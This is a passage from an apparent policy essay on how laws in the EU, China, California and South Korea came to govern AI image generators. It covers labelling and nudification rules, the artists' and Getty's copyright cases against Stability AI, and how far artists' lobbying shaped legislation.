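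A German case shows that an opt-out may achieve little. The photographer Robert Kneschke, who later counted the AI images on Adobe Stock, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which copyright owners cannot opt out of. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. A company can therefore train a commercial generator on a collection that a research group compiled, and the opt-out would restrict the company only if it bound the company separately.

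The AI Act closed part of this gap. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose AI models have needed a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs under Article 4, wherever they train the models. They must also publish a summary of their training material.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to post a general description of their training data, including whether any of it is under copyright. A second bill, AB 412, which legislators were still considering in June 2026, would also require them to identify the copyrighted works. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt's *ai training* page that nobody could comply, because the U.S. Copyright Office has no list of protected works that a computer can search.

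### The labelling laws

China was the first country with binding rules that explicitly covered image generators. Its internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion came out, and the final rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Companies that offer an image generator must put a technical mark on everything it produces and a conspicuous label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and nobody may remove the labels.

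A further set of measures, in force since 1 September 2025, comes much closer to what the art sites did. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it, with no exception for fantasy. Platforms then check the file for a hidden mark and label the post as AI-generated if they find one. If they find no mark but the user has declared the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

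Pixiv asked users to declare AI work in October 2022 and gave itself the power to overrule their declarations in May 2023. The Chinese system does both, and has the advantage of showing viewers how sure the platform is. This might have spared artists such as Ben Moran an outright accusation, though they would not have liked a label reading "suspected" either.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits duties between the companies that make generators and the people who use them (Barata Mir, 2025, *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*). Companies must ensure that generated content carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect it as artificial. A person or business that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this to viewers. Recital 134 of the Act limits the term "deepfake" to content that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic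 (reproduced in *Recital 134* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

The duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which describes most people who post to a gallery for fun. For evidently artistic or fictional work, a brief notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. A hobbyist who posts an AI dragon on an art site in France therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, but the company that made the generator has to put a hidden mark in the file.

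Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported. But the Digital Omnibus gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks if their generators were already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The generators that started the arguments of 2022, if anyone still offered them, were therefore among the last to come under the rule.

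California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in every image, video and audio file their systems generate, let users add a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. If a company licenses its generator to someone who disables the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2024. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the state later moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

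South Korea's framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies offering generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it, mark the output, and clearly disclose that a picture or recording is AI-generated when it is hard to tell from a real one. As in the EU, they can give notice for artistic work in a way that does not interfere with enjoying it. The duties apply to companies that provide AI products and services, so an illustrator who only uses one does not have to label the result. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

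These laws have little in common with the rules on pixiv and DeviantArt. Both sites require anyone who posts a generated picture of a unicorn to label it. The EU, Californian and South Korean laws require nothing of that person, although the generator's maker may have marked the file. Of these laws, only China's requires the poster to declare it.

### The ban on "nudification"

The EU's newest rule concerns the harm that communities were least able to stop. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying systems intended to generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a system that was not built for that purpose but can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if its maker has not taken reasonable precautions.

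This second part addresses the difficulty Gorwa and Veale described, that a host cannot tell from a model how people will use it. The EU instead considers what the model's maker did to prevent misuse. The regulation's recitals mention filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and blocking prompts. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how the maker releases the system, including as open source. It is not obvious what precautions would be enough for a model that anyone can download and alter.

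The ban covers only realistic depictions, so it would not apply to an anime-style drawing of a real person. Someone using a generator privately also falls outside the AI Act's definition of a user. Another EU law fills part of that gap by requiring member states to make sharing such images without consent a crime by June 2027. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing them without consent a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint.

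Celebrity subreddits had banned fake photographs years earlier, and Civitai had prohibited sexual images of real people while hosting the models that people used to make such images. The EU's recitals mention neither. The EU's stated reasons are the spread of nudification apps and the harm to women and children.

### Who came first?

The table shows the earliest rule of each kind among the cases covered here. The dates for laws include those of failed bills and of laws with a narrow scope.

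| Matter | Art site or community | Large company | First law proposed | First law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling realistic fakes | No early rule | Twitter, early 2020 | US Congress, June 2019 | China and California, January 2020 |
| Labelling any AI picture | Newgrounds, August 2022, for AI backgrounds | Adobe Stock, December 2022 | China, January 2022, hidden marks only | China, January 2023, hidden marks; September 2025, declaration by the person posting |
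| Imitating a style | pixiv, May 2023 | OpenAI, October 2023 | None for visual style | None |
| Selling AI images | Niconico, October 2022, for creator payments | Getty Images, September 2022 | None | None |
| Consent to training | DeviantArt, November 2022 | OpenAI, August 2023, for its web crawler | EU, 2018, as an addition to the copyright directive | EU, June 2019; national laws due by June 2021 |

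Communities made rules before the law did only for the labelling of ordinary AI pictures, and even there China had drafted a requirement for hidden marks before Newgrounds asked users to mention AI backgrounds. The law came first on realistic fakes and training, and there is no law on style or resale.

The comparison also covers only written rules. This makes communities look slower than they were, because governments publish their drafts while there are few dated records of informal norms.

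### How long was the governance lag?

The length of the lag depends mostly on the starting date. Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022 is the natural choice for image generators in wide use. Someone who thinks the technology began with the first CLIP notebooks would choose January 2021, and someone mainly interested in deepfakes would choose December 2017. The table shows the number of months from each date to the month each law began to apply.

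| Law | From December 2017 | From January 2021 | From August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules, January 2023 | 61 | 24 | 5 |
| China's labelling measures, September 2025 | 93 | 56 | 37 |
| South Korea's AI law, January 2026 | 97 | 60 | 41 |
| EU's Article 50 and California's act, August 2026 | 104 | 67 | 48 |
| EU's marking duty for older generators, December 2026 | 108 | 71 | 52 |

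The law arrived five months after Stable Diffusion in China and four years after it in the EU. Counted from 2017, China also took more than five years. Its short lag after Stable Diffusion was partly luck, because its regulator had begun drafting rules with deepfakes in mind and was finishing them when the image generators arrived.

The EU's deadline for national laws on training consent fell 14 months before Stable Diffusion came out. This is the opposite of the lag that the pacing problem predicts, but a law can come early and still leave people without a practical remedy.

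The date the law arrived is also open to argument. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, 22 months after Stable Diffusion's release, and then gave companies another 26 months before Article 50 applied. Lawmakers therefore chose more than half of the delay. California's legislature passed its act in only eight months, and the act took effect 23 months later. Marchant's complaint that legislatures have become slow fits the EU's three years of negotiation, but not California.

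Businesses have a reasonable case for a waiting period before a law applies, because marking images in a way that survives editing is difficult and companies need time to agree on a method. However, a law that had passed but did not yet apply in 2025 did not help people tell whether a picture was real.

Art sites mostly acted within weeks. Pixiv had a label and a filter for AI-generated images 28 days after NovelAI released its generator. Sites can also change their rules within days, and pixiv warned users that it might. Comparing their speed with that of governments is a little unfair, because pixiv did not have to consult 27 countries or consider fines for people who had never joined the site.

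### The artists' case against Stability AI

Some artists sued under existing laws rather than waiting for new ones. Copyright lawsuits could settle whether developers needed permission, which was what artists most wanted to know, but they do not end the governance lag as this history defines it.

The case that Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought in January 2023 is still far from a verdict. *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, by Ball, Lalla and colleagues, notes that on 30 October 2023 Judge William Orrick became the first federal judge to rule on an early challenge to claims of this kind. He dismissed most of the claims but let Andersen continue with one against Stability AI. The artists then filed an expanded complaint with more plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski.

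In August 2024 Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to continue. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he found it plausible that the generator is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form, and that distributing the generator amounts to distributing the works. Both theories depend on whether the program contains the works in some form, and Orrick left that question for the next stage.

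The court case was essentially the same dispute that Ogbogu Kalu had with his critics, this time with expert witnesses. Kalu had argued that the program was too small to contain the pictures it was trained on, and the artists need to show that it contains their pictures.

On 28 September 2026, Judge Orrick gave the artists more time over Stability AI's objection, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists' opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. A later hearing will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and could decide the case without a trial. Orrick had already moved that hearing to 17 February 2027 earlier in the year, and it is now on 29 September 2027. He wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

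The trial was once set for 8 September 2026, but that day has passed and there is no new date. Even if the hearing goes ahead as planned, it will come 56 months after the artists sued, which is longer than the EU took to apply Article 50 after Stable Diffusion's release.

The remaining copyright claims in the case are against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, a company that helped develop Stable Diffusion. Midjourney also still faces claims under the Lanham Act, the trademark law. These rest partly on a list of thousands of artists' names that Midjourney's founder shared on Discord as styles the program could imitate. Users had been compiling similar lists since 2021 to help one another write prompts. The artists' lawyers cite the founder's list as evidence that Midjourney was trading on their clients' names.

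The claim that DeviantArt broke its own privacy policies is no longer part of the case, so artists who relied on the site's promises will have to win on copyright.

As of 5 November 2026, other American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

### Getty's cases in London and California

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, and its most important claim was that training Stable Diffusion on its photographs infringed copyright. Getty dropped this claim during the trial, before any ruling on it, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade publication Press Gazette. Copyright law applies country by country, so a developer can avoid a British claim about training by doing the training elsewhere.

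British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy". Getty's remaining argument was that Stable Diffusion was one, because making it in Britain would have infringed Getty's rights. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, as Adde explains. The judge, Joanna Smith, reasoned that a model that has never stored the photographs cannot be a copy of them. In California, Orrick had thought it at least plausible that the same program was an infringing copy, though he was deciding only whether the case could continue.

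The High Court's order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) dismisses the training claims and records that Getty pursued them until closing submissions and then abandoned them. The judge wanted to prevent anyone from suggesting later that the court had ruled on training. She let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling the point novel and important for software in general, but refused to let Stability AI appeal against her finding that some of its images had infringed Getty's trade marks.

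Getty took its argument about importing to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain needs permission, because Getty gave up that claim.

At the hearing in December 2025, the judge mentioned that Stability AI had retired every version of the program in the case. In a clear example of the pacing problem, the court spent nearly three years on a generator that nobody would be supplying by the time it ruled, though people still had the copies they had downloaded.

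Getty's parallel case in California will take longer. Jury selection is scheduled for 18 January 2028 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025). Stability AI got one of the seven counts dismissed in April 2026 (Weld, *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, 2026).

### Did lawmakers listen to artists?

Karla Ortiz was the most visible link between the protests and Washington. On 12 July 2023 she testified before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, alongside representatives of Stability AI, Adobe and Universal Music and a law professor. She asked for consent, credit and compensation for artists whose work developers used. Notebook users had credited one another, and Ortiz was asking Congress to extend that credit to these artists.

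Adobe's representative, Dana Rao, suggested a new federal right against impersonation, which would have let artists act against people who used AI to copy their style for commercial gain. Universal Music's representative asked for federal protection of people's voices and likenesses. The subcommittee's two leaders, Chris Coons and Thom Tillis, later sponsored a bill to protect voices and likenesses, the NO FAKES Act, as the music industry had requested. No bill protecting visual style followed.

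The Concept Art Association, an American group for artists who design characters and settings for films and games, organised a longer campaign. In December 2022, the month of the ArtStation protest, it began raising about $270,000 online, largely to pay for a lobbyist in Washington. In April 2024 Representative Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would have made developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had trained on, but it did not pass. The association publicly supported the bill, as did much larger organisations, including the Writers Guild and the recording industry's trade body. It is therefore plausible, but not documented, that the association influenced the wording.

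The U.S. Copyright Office gave artists a more open way to be heard. In August 2023 it asked the public for comments on AI and received more than 10,000. Its 2024 report on digital replicas repeats artists' complaints in some detail, so officials clearly read them, but the Office recommended against protecting artistic style.

Artists' complaints may have weakened the case for a law protecting their styles. The complaints had led OpenAI to make DALL·E 3 refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and the U.S. Copyright Office then counted such voluntary refusals among the reasons a law might not be necessary.

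In its later draft on training, the Office suggested that imitating a style could harm an artist's market, which is closer to what artists had argued. The draft is about existing law and does not bind courts.

In Europe, illustrators and comics artists founded the European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in early 2023 to lobby on the AI Act. That June the European Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of their copyrighted training material, and the final law includes a version of this requirement. Artists had asked for something like it, so they plausibly influenced the law. But publishers, record companies and authors' societies were asking too, and they had far more money and experience.

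The EU also uses codes of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties. The code for general-purpose models, from July 2025, commits signatories to obey robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs if these are technically workable and widely adopted. The code doesn't name "noai", a tag that DeviantArt invented, but the tag could plausibly qualify, which would give it some legal weight.

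A second code, which the law firm COBALT notes is voluntary, covers the marking of AI content. The Commission has also published guidelines, and Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) lists them alongside the code and the law for each duty. The Digital Omnibus made clear that signing such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. An early draft of the code distinguished fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, a distinction pixiv and DeviantArt had struggled with since 2022. The resemblance alone does not show that officials had looked at art sites, because anyone who tries to label pictures will eventually face the same problem.

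The same is true of China's 2025 measures. They are the closest match to pixiv's rules, and Lofter's artists had protested in China two years earlier, but no official document connects the measures with Lofter or with illustrators. Chinese platforms and regulators had been dealing with deepfake labels since 2020.

| Possible influence | What is known | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' complaints on the Copyright Office's reports | The 2024 report repeats them | Documented, but no new law |
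| Ortiz's testimony on federal law | Senators heard it; no law on style or training consent followed | Hearing documented, effect unsupported |
| Concept Art Association on Schiff's bill | It publicly supported the bill, which failed | Support documented, effect on the text plausible |
| Artists' lobbying on the AI Act's training summary | They asked for disclosure, as did larger groups | Plausible |
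| "Noai" on the EU's code for general-purpose models | The code covers widely adopted opt-outs and names only robots.txt | Plausible |
| Art sites' labels on Article 50 | The deepfake duty dates from April 2021, before the labels | Unsupported |
| Art sites' labels on China's 2025 measures | The two systems are similar | Unsupported |

The claim that the law followed the communities would need strong evidence that one set of written rules influenced another, but this is where the evidence is weakest. Lawmakers had their own reasons for requiring labels, which the AI Act's recitals list as deception, fraud and manipulation. The Act's exception for evidently artistic work shows that protecting illustrators from competition was not the aim. Where artists did have an effect, individuals and associations had spent time and money approaching officials directly. The moderators of r/Dune and the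 owners of Newgrounds had solved their own problem and had little reason to write to EU officials.
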